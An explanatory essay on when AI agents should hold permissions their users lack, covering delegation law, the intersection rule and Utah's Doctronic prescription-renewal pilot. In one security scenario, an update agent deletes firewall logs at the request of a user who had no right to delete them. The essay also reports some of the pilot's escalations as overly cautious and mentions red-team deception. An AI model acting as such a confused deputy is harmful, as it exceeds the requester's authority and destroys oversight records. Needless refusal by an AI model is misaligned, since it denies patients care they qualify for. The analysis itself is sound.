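# When an AI agent should hold permissions its own human principal lacks

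## What it means for an agent to hold a permission its user lacks

AI agents are software systems, usually built on a large language model, that plan and carry out tasks for people, such as booking a trip or sorting a mailbox. Most work within the rights of the person using them, but some can do things that person is not permitted to do. For example, a patient whose blood-pressure prescription has run out cannot authorize a renewal herself. The law leaves that to licensed clinicians, so she has to ask one. In a scheme like Utah's prescribing pilots, however, the software she is talking to can authorize it.

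The patient is the agent's *user*, the person it serves directly. She also appears to be its *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. The *deployer* is the company or institution that runs the agent and offers it to her. The *grantor* is whoever has the power to give the permission. For prescriptions this is a state regulator, and in other cases it may be a laboratory or the owner of an account. An *added permission* is one the agent holds and its user does not.

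Security engineers use "principal" differently, to mean any identity that can hold permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, advises developers to build each agent "as a distinct principal". This means giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, and does not affect whom the agent serves.

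### Legal, technical and informational permission

A legal permission makes it lawful to do something that would otherwise break a rule. A license is a standing permission of this kind, while a waiver is a narrower one in which an authority agrees not to apply certain rules to a certain party, often for a limited time. A technical permission is a credential that a computer system accepts, such as a key that lets a program send orders to a pharmacy. An informational permission is access to data.

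The renewal agent needs legal permission to authorize the medicine, a key that the pharmacy's system accepts, and access to the patient's medication history, some of which she may never have seen herself. Different people control each of these. A regulator can waive a licensing rule without having any say over whether a pharmacy's software recognizes the agent's key, and an administrator can issue a working key without any regulator knowing. An agent with a waiver but no key cannot do its job, but an agent with a key and no legal permission is more dangerous because its unlawful orders go through.

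### Ordinary delegation

When a person tells an agent to do something she could have done herself, nobody needs to create a new right. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, treat it as a settled feature of delegated authority that the delegate is the principal's means of exercising an entitlement she already has. They compare the delegate to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient unable to make them. The surrogate exercises the patient's own authority, so blocking the surrogate amounts to blocking the patient.

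Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, give the most exact definition. They are interested in who should decide whether a person may let an agent operate her account on a shopping or messaging platform: the platform, the person, or a certification scheme that protects agents meeting set standards. The right they have in mind is an account holder's right to authorize an automated proxy to use privileges she already has, and it has four properties:

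- It is revocable. The user can end the agent's access, since otherwise delegation would start to look like handing over the account.
- It is identity-preserving. The user remains the account holder and the agent acts as her representative.
- It is scope-limited. The agent can do only what falls within both the user's existing privileges and the authorization she gave.
- It is mode-specific. The right concerns how she exercises a privilege, by hand or through software, and leaves alone the question of whether she has it.

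Under this definition, delegation never enlarges the user's rights, as Zhang and Xu state explicitly. An added permission can share some of the properties of delegation, since a grantor can make it revocable and narrow. But it cannot be scope-limited in their sense, because it lies outside the user's privileges by definition. It is also not mode-specific, because the patient has no manual way to authorize her renewal that the software could speed up.

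### The intersection rule

Engineers have a simple way of keeping delegation within these bounds. Under the *intersection rule*, an agent may do only what both its own settings and its user's current permissions allow. Suppose a clinic runs an assistant on its patient portal, with settings that somebody has drawn rather loosely:

| Action | May the patient do it? | Do the assistant's settings allow it? | Result |
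|---|---|---|---|
| Read her own medication list | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Send a message to her doctor | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read another patient's medication list | No | Yes | Refused |
| Authorize a renewal | No | Yes | Refused |

U is the set of things the patient may do, and A is the set that the assistant's settings allow. The assistant's effective permissions are U ∩ A, which here contains only reading her own list. If G is the set of acts that a grantor has approved for the assistant even when its user may not do them, the effective permissions become (U ∩ A) ∪ G. For a renewal agent, G should contain only "authorize a renewal", so the assistant still cannot open another patient's list. An added permission is an exception to the rule for one row of the table, and a deployer who switches the rule off to allow it has done much more than the grantor approved.

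Working systems already follow the rule. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives the example of a user called Alice who opens a file through an application. The storage service checks whether the file is in Alice's own drive and whether the application has permission to read files on her behalf. The request fails if either check fails, so Alice cannot open files in a colleague's drive even if the application has permission to read files.

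Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, state the rule formally for AI agents and add a further condition. An agent can reach a resource only if a user who may use that resource has given it authority, the resource falls within what the user delegated, and the agent is working in an active context that covers the resource. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent has a session open in the engineering department's area, which contains a folder Bob may view, so the agent may view it too. The agent loses access when the hour runs out or the session leaves that area.

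When a system checks permissions matters because they can change while an agent is running. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that if a system checks them only when the agent starts up, an attacker can exploit an "allow" that is out of date. When a user loses a permission, the agent should lose it at the same time.

Official guidance takes a similar but less strict line. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, suggests as a rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent permissions beyond their own. American courts show signs of a comparable approach. Pattison and colleagues read the preliminary injunction in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity as pointing to a standard under which an agent needs authorization from both the user and the platform.

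### Why somebody other than the user must grant it

The patient cannot give the agent authority to prescribe, because she does not have that authority herself. She can agree to the agent's terms, share her records, consent to treatment and tell the agent to go ahead, but none of these actions authorizes it to prescribe.

Agency law, the body of law on acting for others, has long contained a rule of this kind. Chest of Books' *General Rule As To Power To Be Principal*, an older American text, states that what a person "has no power to do personally he cannot acquire power to do" through somebody else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the common law, uses a test of capacity. Under section 3.04, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an individual can be a principal if she would have the capacity to act in person at the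 time the agent acts, which is also when a well-built permission check is applied.

According to the older text, however, a person who lacks capacity to contract for himself may still contract for somebody who has it. A teenager, for example, can buy goods on behalf of an adult employer. The renewal agent is the reverse case, because it has authority that its user lacks. Human pharmacists, lawyers and brokers are often in that position too, and they get their licenses from the state or a professional body, not from the client.

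Agency law is a limited guide here because "capacity" in these rules mostly means the ability to bind oneself legally, as an adult of sound mind can. The patient has that capacity but lacks a license, so the rule's reasoning fits her case better than its wording does.

There is also doubt about whether software can be an agent at all. Kleinberger (2011) says that a machine or computer program cannot be one in law, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement's definition, which Kolt (2025) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*, requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and it is hard to say what would count as agreement by a program. Kolt still finds agency law useful as a source of principles for designing and regulating AI agents, such as the duty to stay within the authority granted. That seems the right use of it. The conclusion about the patient does not depend on whether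 the software is an agent or merely a tool, since using a tool does not give anyone the power to prescribe.

Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, described in section 3.03 of the Restatement, a person who leads others to reasonably believe that someone else acts for her can face the legal consequences of the other's actions, even if she did not authorize them. By analogy, a clinic that tells pharmacies to trust orders from its software might have to answer for a bad order. But the doctrine only determines who bears the consequences, and does not make an unlicensed prescription valid.

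The permission therefore has to come from someone other than the user, and who that is depends on the kind of permission. A legal permission, such as permission to prescribe drugs, usually comes from a regulator or a legislature. The deployer often can't grant it any more than the patient can, because a software company has no medical license. The regulator doesn't prescribe drugs itself, but it has the power to decide who may. The owner of a bank account, by contrast, passes on a power he already has when he lets an assistant's agent make payments from it.

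Whoever administers the system grants technical permissions. Microsoft distinguishes access on behalf of a signed-in user, where the intersection rule applies, from access under an application's own identity. According to Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, an ordinary user cannot consent to the second kind of access; an administrator or the owner of the application's identity in the system must do so.

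This is consistent with the IMDA rule of thumb, which limits only what a user can hand to an agent. The same passage allows for permissions that come from an agent's role or task. Ibrahim and Li are stricter. Their model requires every agent's access to trace back, through a chain of delegations, to a human who is permitted to use the resource. A renewal agent could fit this model if the chain began with a physician, but a waiver that let the software prescribe without authority delegated by a clinician would not.

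Even strong advocates of agents' access to online services do not argue for giving agents permissions their users lack. Pattison and colleagues want a presumption that a user's agent may go wherever the user may go. But they list conduct that would be unlawful for the user among the legitimate grounds for restricting agents, and one of their examples is the unauthorized practice of a regulated profession. Their argument rests on the user's existing entitlement, so a permission the user lacks needs a separate justification.

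### Deliberate and accidental grants

Many agents hold extra permissions that nobody meant to give them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. An office assistant running on an over-privileged account is another example. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organization gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it and nothing checks the permissions of the person asking. Security engineers call such an agent a *confused deputy*.

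IMDA describes how Dayos, an enterprise software company, gave its internal IT tickets to an agent. Dayos first scored each type of ticket by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent now handles password resets and access requests without an engineer. These belong to a tier that makes up 60% of tickets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The agent may not handle production deployments or changes to permissions. An employee who files an access request presumably cannot grant it herself, so the agent holds a modest permission that she lacks, which someone chose to give and to limit.

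A grant is deliberate when someone with the power to give the permission has decided that this agent may perform this act for users who may not. Microsoft gives the example of an administrator who lets an application update every user's profile, and observes that the administrator is judging the application rather than the user. This is harmless while the application acts on behalf of signed-in users, since the intersection rule still limits each of them to what they may do themselves. If the same application runs under its own identity, that check disappears, and unless the developer rebuilds it, any employee may be able to change a colleague's profile by asking. Such a grant is better classed as accidental, because the administrator approved the application's access but nobody decided that every employee should be able to use it.

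The usual security advice, *least privilege*, is to give an agent no more access than its function requires. The intersection rule instead compares the agent's access with its user's, so an agent can satisfy one rule and violate the other. An assistant that can delete its user's mail when it only needs to read it has too much access for its function, but no more than its user has. A renewal agent that can only authorize renewals has exactly the access its function requires, even though its user lacks that permission.

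An accidental grant can be fixed by removing the permissions the user lacks. A deliberate grant exists to give the agent those permissions, so the grantor has to justify letting the agent perform the function at all. The agencies set a fairly high bar for this, advising organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Authorizing medicines is hard to describe as either, so a grantor who lets software do it is going against that advice and should be able to explain why.

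## Deciding whether the agent should have the permission at all

Any such explanation has to begin with the restriction itself. The patient may not authorize her own renewal for a reason, and usually for several. Whether an agent should do it for her depends on what becomes of those reasons once the agent takes over. A grantor can work through five questions:

1. Why may the user not do this herself?
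2. For each reason, does giving the act to an agent remove the reason, leave it standing, or offer the user a way round it?
3. Could another arrangement meet the user's need without an added permission?
4. Does the present delay harm the people the agent would serve?
5. How much damage could a wrong act do, and could anyone undo it?

The first question is whether the restriction on users is sound. An agent that lets users get around a sound restriction should not have the permission, however long the queue is. If the restriction is unsound, it is usually better to lift it for everyone.

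### Why the user may not act herself

Lack of skill is the most common reason a principal doesn't have a permission. Under American law, a drug needs a prescription if it is unsafe to use without a licensed practitioner's supervision. It may be unsafe because of its toxicity, how people take it, or the "collateral measures" that safe use requires. *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on selling more drugs without a prescription, lists examples of these measures, including taking a proper history, examining the patient, ordering the right tests, making a diagnosis and following the treatment through. The FDA accepts that technology can now do some of this without a practitioner's direct involvement.

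If a principal lacks a permission because they lack the skill, that reason stops applying to the agent only if it can do everything the particular act requires. Software can take a medical history and compare a test result with a limit, but a chat-based agent cannot listen to a patient's heart. Renewing a prescription requires less than writing the first one, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

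Other restrictions exist because the user may have a motive to misuse the permission. The agent's skill helps less here, because the user can give it false information. Someone who wants opioids to sell can learn which answers produce a prescription and give those answers next time. Unless the agent relies on evidence the user cannot shape, such as a result sent directly by a laboratory, users can get around the restriction through it. The patching agent that deleted firewall logs allowed this kind of bypass, since the person asking had no right to delete them.

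Information may be off limits because it is private or because it is dangerous. An agent can sometimes use private information without passing it on. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which oversees the state's pilots, points out in a memorandum on missing records that a full health record may contain a clinician's suspicion that a patient is diverting her medicine to other people. An agent could read such a note and send the case to a physician without telling the patient why. Dangerous information is harder to handle, because an agent that explains a hazardous laboratory method to someone who isn't allowed to know it has already disclosed it, and carrying out the method for that person may be no safer.

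The law also reserves some acts for people who can be held accountable for them. A patient can sue a physician and a licensing board can discipline one, but an agent has no license to lose and no money to pay damages, so this reason for the restriction applies to every agent. The grantor has to find a person or company to take responsibility, and should check that they have accepted it. The Utah office found that Doctronic, a company in its renewal pilots, said in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The office proposed striking the clause.

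When a permission is restricted to ration something, whether the agent should have it depends on what is scarce. If only clinicians' time is scarce, an agent that uses none of it removes the reason for the restriction. If the resource itself is scarce, such as hours on a shared laboratory instrument, the agent doesn't ease the shortage and may help its own users jump the queue. Antibiotics are a less obvious example, because every course makes resistance a little more likely for everyone. An agent that authorized more courses, faster, could do harm even if each patient was glad to get the drug.

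### Alternatives to an added permission

Sometimes the grantor can drop the restriction instead. In 2023 the FDA approved nonprescription sale of a daily contraceptive pill and of two naloxone nasal sprays, which reverse opioid overdoses. In each case it judged that the label told consumers enough to use the drug safely. If nearly every user can do something safely, the grantor doesn't need to restrict it to agents.

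When a drug's label is not enough, the FDA's 2024 rule lets the manufacturer sell it without a prescription if consumers must first meet an additional condition, such as passing a questionnaire on a website. In the agency's hypothetical example, a consumer answers the questions, the program calculates her risk of a serious side effect from Drug X, and she can buy the drug only if the risk is acceptable. She holds the permission to buy, subject to that condition, while the software checks her eligibility and has no power to prescribe.

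Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic and his colleagues tried this approach in a study called TACTiC, using a 5 mg daily dose of rosuvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin. Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* describes the design. The researchers recruited people through advertisements for a heart health study and asked them to enter their medical details, blood pressure and cholesterol results into a web app. The app applied the 2018 American cholesterol guidelines and returned "OK to use", "Ask a doctor" or "Do not use". Of the 12,624 people who completed the assessment, 10,332 got "Do not use".

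The app directed the others to a virtual visit with a clinician. The clinician did not know what they had entered and judged their eligibility from verified laboratory and blood-pressure data. Those who qualified bought the drug themselves, received it at home, and had to pass a shorter assessment before each reorder over six months. The study included 1,196 people.

The app's result and the clinician's agreed in 90.7% of cases at the start and 98.1% at the end. Participants' LDL cholesterol fell by 35.5% on average. Nobody had a serious adverse event related to the drug, but 7.1% stopped taking it because of adverse events (Cleveland Clinic, 2024).

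These results are good, but they answer a fairly narrow question. Clinicians saw only people whom the app had not refused, so the 90.7% does not measure how often it wrongly turned people away. An earlier study by the same researchers, published in 2021, did check refusals. The app agreed with clinicians in 481 of 500 cases, but 458 of those were people who should not have had the drug. It correctly accepted 23 people, wrongly accepted 3 and wrongly rejected 14, so it erred toward refusing people and missed many of those it was supposed to help.

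AstraZeneca, which sells rosuvastatin under the brand name Crestor, funded TACTiC. The participants also had little reason to lie. The same questionnaire would be much less useful for a drug people want to misuse, and the FDA considers that risk separately for each application.

This route is slow and expensive. A manufacturer must apply for each drug, and the FDA estimates that development costs $47.3 million, compared with $31.1 million for an ordinary nonprescription drug. The agency postponed the rule's start twice, the second time to May 27, 2025 (Livornese, 2025, *No ACNU Yet; Effective Date Delayed Again*). It had not approved any drug under the rule when it published its *7 Things to Know* guide for consumers. Manufacturers also complain that the FDA does not make clear what counts as success in a consumer behavior study (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Stakeholders ask FDA for more clarity, predictability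 for nonprescription drugs*). A state regulator or a clinic cannot take this route on its own, and makers of cheap generic drugs may never find it worth the money.

It makes sense for the user to qualify for the permission herself when she will need it often and can learn the skill. An employee who will use an instrument every week should take the training course, but few patients would study pharmacology to renew one prescription.

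Adding human professionals keeps the judgment and responsibility with people. Training new ones takes years, but a state can more quickly expand what existing ones are allowed to do. For example, Utah's pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization if the medicine is non-controlled, the patient is taking it, and the pharmacy has it on file. They can dispense a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed.

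The agent can also collect the patient's history and test results and draft the renewal for a clinician to approve or reject. Reviewing the draft takes the clinician much less time than a visit would. With this arrangement, the agent needs no added permission, and a licensed person is responsible for the decision. This should be the default wherever a clinician is available to sign.

### The access argument

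The main argument for going further is the shortage of clinicians. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) argue that it creates urgent demand for agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each one. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman explained that AI can make existing clinicians more productive, but there are too few of them for this to close a gap of tens of thousands of physicians. Agents that take over a defined part of care, he argued, add capacity.

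How tight the cap is depends on how carefully clinicians check what they sign. Primary's *The next medical provider*, an essay from a venture capital firm, describes a scenario in which one physician cosigns 200 AI-drafted encounters a day and covers more than 12,000 people. At that rate the existing workforce could in theory cover every American, and the cap would hardly matter. But 200 signatures in an eight-hour day leave less than two and a half minutes for each, even if the physician sees none of the patients whose cases the agents escalate to her. That isn't enough time for much of a check, and the cap still limits how many encounters she can review carefully enough for the review to be worthwhile.

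Some people doubt that human review helps at all. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, adding a human to correct it is likely to make it worse. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". The JAMA argument applies only after someone has shown that AI is consistently better at the task, so it is no reason to skip review before then. Bergman himself suggests that a newly licensed agent might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician, which is close to preparing the act for a human to sign.

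Substitution could also weaken the human skills it relies on. Eric Bressman, another researcher in the Penn LDI interview, warns of deskilling, in which clinicians lose abilities they no longer use, and of "never-skilling", in which trainees do not acquire them. Agents will hand their hardest cases to these same clinicians. Emanuel and colleagues treat deskilling as a reason to expect AI to pull further ahead, but it is equally a reason to worry about what happens when an agent has to stop. A single renewal pilot probably has a negligible effect on clinicians' skills, but the effect would matter if agents took over most routine prescribing.

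Granting the permission also risks unequal care. Robert Wachter, though a coauthor of the licensing proposal, expects AI-aided physicians to be the highest tier of care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class", a view that the JAMA essay quotes in order to reject it. The people most likely to get AI alone are those in Bergman's own example, the patients of a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians. If their realistic alternative is no care, a competent agent is an improvement, but it could become an excuse to stop recruiting physicians. Grantors can reduce that risk by keeping care from physicians available, much as the FDA arranged for prescription versions of drugs to stay on the market for people who cannot use the technology.

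Advocates tend to assume that delay does harm. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, calls shortages and waits "present harms, not hypothetical ones". In some cases, good evidence shows that software can shorten a delay that matters. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomized trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

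The evidence on renewals is weaker. The Utah office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to not taking medicines as prescribed. But that includes people who forget or who cannot afford the drug, so it does not show how many deaths faster renewals would prevent. The office also says 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, but some of them take no medicine and others can use telehealth. A grantor should ask the deployer how many of its likely users run out of medicine, how long they go without it, and what happens to them.

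### Do the restrictions protect incumbents?

Advocates of clinical AI also charge that restrictions protect professionals rather than patients. According to its summary, the Cicero Institute's bill would require a two-thirds vote for any rule that restricts what clinical AI may do, so that decisions rest on safety data and not on "professional turf wars". The suspicion has some basis, since physicians earn money from visits that agents could replace, and their main American associations hold that AI should stay in a supporting role. But the advocates have interests too. Advisory Board (2026) identifies two of the JAMA essay's authors as Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, and Neal Khosla, the chief executive of Curai Health.

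When judging a restriction, it is better to ask whether it still serves one of the reasons for having it than to look at either side's motives. When the FDA was writing its 2024 rule, many commenters wanted it to require a pharmacist consultation before each sale. The agency refused because a consultation that wasn't needed for safe use would only limit access. In Utah, members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about several drugs on Doctronic's list. The state office consulted clinical experts and proposed removing one of the drugs, flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

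Both demands would have reserved work for professionals, and in each case the regulator considered what the demand would do for patients. A two-thirds rule is a cruder answer to protectionism because it makes every restriction harder to adopt, including those the safety data support.

### Reversibility and the size of the harm

Even an agent that passes these tests will make mistakes. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to undo. More severe harm isn't always harder to undo. A painful rash from a cream may clear up when the patient stops using it, while even a mild stroke can leave permanent damage.

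Whether a harm can be reversed also depends on somebody noticing it in time. If a drug slowly damages a patient's kidneys, stopping it in the first month may prevent lasting harm, but by the twelfth it may be too late, so someone has to check early. An agent also does harm when it wrongly refuses a patient medicine she needs, and the mistake may go unnoticed because she may not come back to complain.

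### Three requests

A patient renewing a blood-pressure prescription lacks the skill to judge whether the drug still suits her, and someone has to be accountable for the decision, but she has little motive to misuse the drug. The agent can make that judgment only if it has the facts about her health. The Utah office concedes that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, because kidney function and blood pressure change and a dispensing record shows neither. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the office proposed requiring a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

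A pharmacist's emergency refill can cover a short gap in treatment, and a clinician's signature is preferable if the patient can get one in time. For patients who can get neither, a lapse may do real harm, while a later check can usually correct a wrong renewal. There is a good case for giving the agent permission to renew their prescriptions, provided the grantor limits it to named drugs, requires recent readings and test results, caps the number of renewals between visits, and makes a physician responsible for each one.

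An opioid request fails at the second question. The user may be in severe pain, or she may be addicted or planning to sell the pills, and an agent that relies on her account cannot reliably tell which. Delay can prolong a patient's suffering, so the access argument has some force. But faster access would also help the people the restriction exists to stop, and a fatal overdose is irreversible. Utah has kept controlled substances out of every prescribing pilot so far. An agent can still help by gathering the history and records for a clinician who decides.

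**A first acne prescription** requires more of the agent than a renewal, because nobody has made a diagnosis yet. The agent has to recognize acne, judge how severe it is and rule out patients for whom the drug is unsafe. But few people would lie to get an acne cream, and the wrong cream will usually do little lasting harm. Waiting for treatment also usually does less harm than it does with blood pressure, so the access argument is weaker. A questionnaire on the FDA's model might work as well, if a manufacturer would pay to develop one.

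That leaves a reasonable case for a supervised trial, mainly because mistakes would do little harm. The argument depends on limits like those in Utah's pilot, which allows only topical treatments for adults and excludes severe cases and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. It does not extend to isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

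## How Utah let AI systems authorize prescriptions

Utah started with prescription renewals. In October 2025, it signed a contract allowing Doctronic's software to authorize renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Doctronic runs a free AI health assistant and sells video visits with physicians. Over the next year, the state's medical board asked for the pilot to stop, and the two sides argued over whether renewing a prescription is routine administration or medical judgment. Nolla Health's acne pilot followed a year after the Doctronic contract.

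In 2024, Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and gave it the power to make *regulatory mitigation agreements*, time-limited contracts under which the state relaxes named rules for one company's AI product. The office cannot make these agreements alone, and for prescriptions it needs the consent of the Division of Professional Licensing, which would otherwise take action against anyone who prescribed without a license. The office published its contract with Doctronic as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although all three parties had signed it by October 24, 2025. The state announced the 12-month contract in January 2026.

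### A renewal, step by step

Suppose the patient whose blood-pressure prescription has run out takes amlodipine, which is on Doctronic's list. Before the software discusses her request, the company must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use her data, and how to complain to the state. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside service that meets a federal standard. The identity check is meant to stop people from collecting the same medicine through several accounts.

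She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, the dose and the prescribing details from the photo and checks that the name on the label is hers. If it cannot, it tells her it is unable to help and gives her an email address for technical support.

Next, the software queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the software must hand the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. Handing a case from the agent to a qualified human is called *escalation*.

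If the records match, the software questions her about her health. The agreement divides this assessment into eight parts:

1. The drug's exact name, dose and frequency, and how she takes it
2. The condition it treats
3. Whether it is working
4. Side effects, or any change in how she responds to it
5. Interactions with her other medicines and supplements
6. Recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the laboratory tests the drug calls for
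7. Allergies
8. Symptoms related to the drug or to the condition

The software compares the patient's information with clinical guidelines. If it judges a renewal appropriate, it sends the order to the pharmacy she has chosen. The order is labeled as coming from an AI system and carries a licensed physician's name. The software escalates the case if her situation falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the drug may be causing a complication. She can ask for a human physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send the order to one.

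The identity service and Surescripts provide evidence that the patient cannot easily change, but most of the assessment depends on her answers. She may not have measured her blood pressure for months, or may not think a recent diagnosis is relevant. In May 2026, Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, said that the AI's interpretation can only be as good as its information, and that patients sometimes leave out parts of their history, intentionally or not (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

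Her own doctor may never hear about the renewal, because Doctronic does not alert the doctor. It reports the renewal to Surescripts, where a connected record system can find it. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic leaves patients to inform their primary care providers.

### What the agent may renew

Doctronic's agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a medicine or change a dose or treatment plan. It can renew each medicine only a limited number of times before the patient has to see a clinician, in person or by video.

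The *formulary*, the closed list of medicines the agent may authorize, had 192 entries when the parties signed. Most are for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list also includes ibuprofen, melatonin and vitamin E, which people can buy without a prescription, at least in some strengths. So the agent received less new authority than the length of the list implies.

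Other drugs on the formulary carry more risk. Five reduce blood clotting, and some of those can cause dangerous bleeding. It leaves out controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills.

### Three phases of review

The agreement as signed has three phases, with less physician review in each:

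| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before an order reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has acted |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system |

In Phase 1, the software in effect drafts renewals for a physician to approve, which requires no added permission. It first uses its added permission in Phase 2, when an order can reach the pharmacy before a physician has seen it. The physician may still catch a mistake, but the patient may already have started taking the pills.

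The agreement requires physicians to review every case in Phase 2, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that phase as a check of 10% of cases.

The agreement lists what Doctronic measures in each phase but doesn't set a score it must reach on any measure to advance. In Phase 1 the company measures how many requests the agent approves, how many orders reach the pharmacy, and the *concordance rate*, the share of the agent's decisions that a human reviewer agrees with. Phase 2 adds the rates at which patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and Phase 3 adds patient satisfaction and speed. Yet according to the Utah office's FAQ, a clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before its supervision becomes lighter.

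The state later changed how it counts cases in Phase 1. According to the office's FAQ, the pilot would originally have left Phase 1 after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines leaves separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must still approve each move.

Counting each drug group separately is a considerable improvement, because with a single count the software could have qualified to renew blood thinners after handling little except statins and blood-pressure pills. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the formulary, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches Phase 2. Groups that few patients request could remain in Phase 1 for the entire pilot.

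### The first five months

The evidence in Doctronic's application was about a different task from renewing prescriptions. The company's two co-founders and their colleagues had compared the software with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. For a renewal, the software instead has to detect what has changed since a clinician last saw the patient.

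Utah published the pilot's first results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review each recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, the other 9%.

A second physician then looked at those cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, this comes to roughly:

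- 66 renewals that the first physician accepted
- 4 renewals that only the second physician accepted
- 2 renewals that neither accepted
- 19 escalations that physicians considered appropriate
- 9 escalations that they considered overly cautious

Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient had not mentioned a kidney problem, the software and the physicians could have reached the same wrong answer. Utah officials said in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that an independent evaluation had begun.

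The state office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Pavelle hopes to add some injectable drugs once the company has shown that the system is safe.

These plans bear out a concern that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had raised in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget's summary, she argues that once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received. A version tuned to approve more requests would need a fresh review, because the earlier concordance rate was measured on a more cautious system. Mello is now on the state's advisory group for healthcare AI.

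About three months after launch, the office wrote on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the cases in which physicians disagreed with the software, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk.

The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. It had heard that patients liked being able to use the service at any hour and in several languages, and that some pharmacists found it convenient. The main argument for the pilot, that fewer patients would go without their medicine, remained untested.

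Outside testers had also tried to make the system misbehave, which is called *red teaming*, and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances. But red teaming is mainly about atypical users who set out to deceive the software. A physician has a chance to catch a deceptive request before the order goes out in Phase 1, but in Phase 2 the physician's check comes too late to stop the order.

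### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended in a letter that the state immediately suspend the Doctronic pilot, pending further discussion. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

They also objected to treating renewals as routine. In their view, a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, adjust the dose if necessary, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and confirm that the medicine still works. Otherwise, a patient might stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

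The complaint about consultation was fair. The state had about ten weeks between the signing and the January announcement to involve the board. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, even presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and promised to share benchmark results with it.

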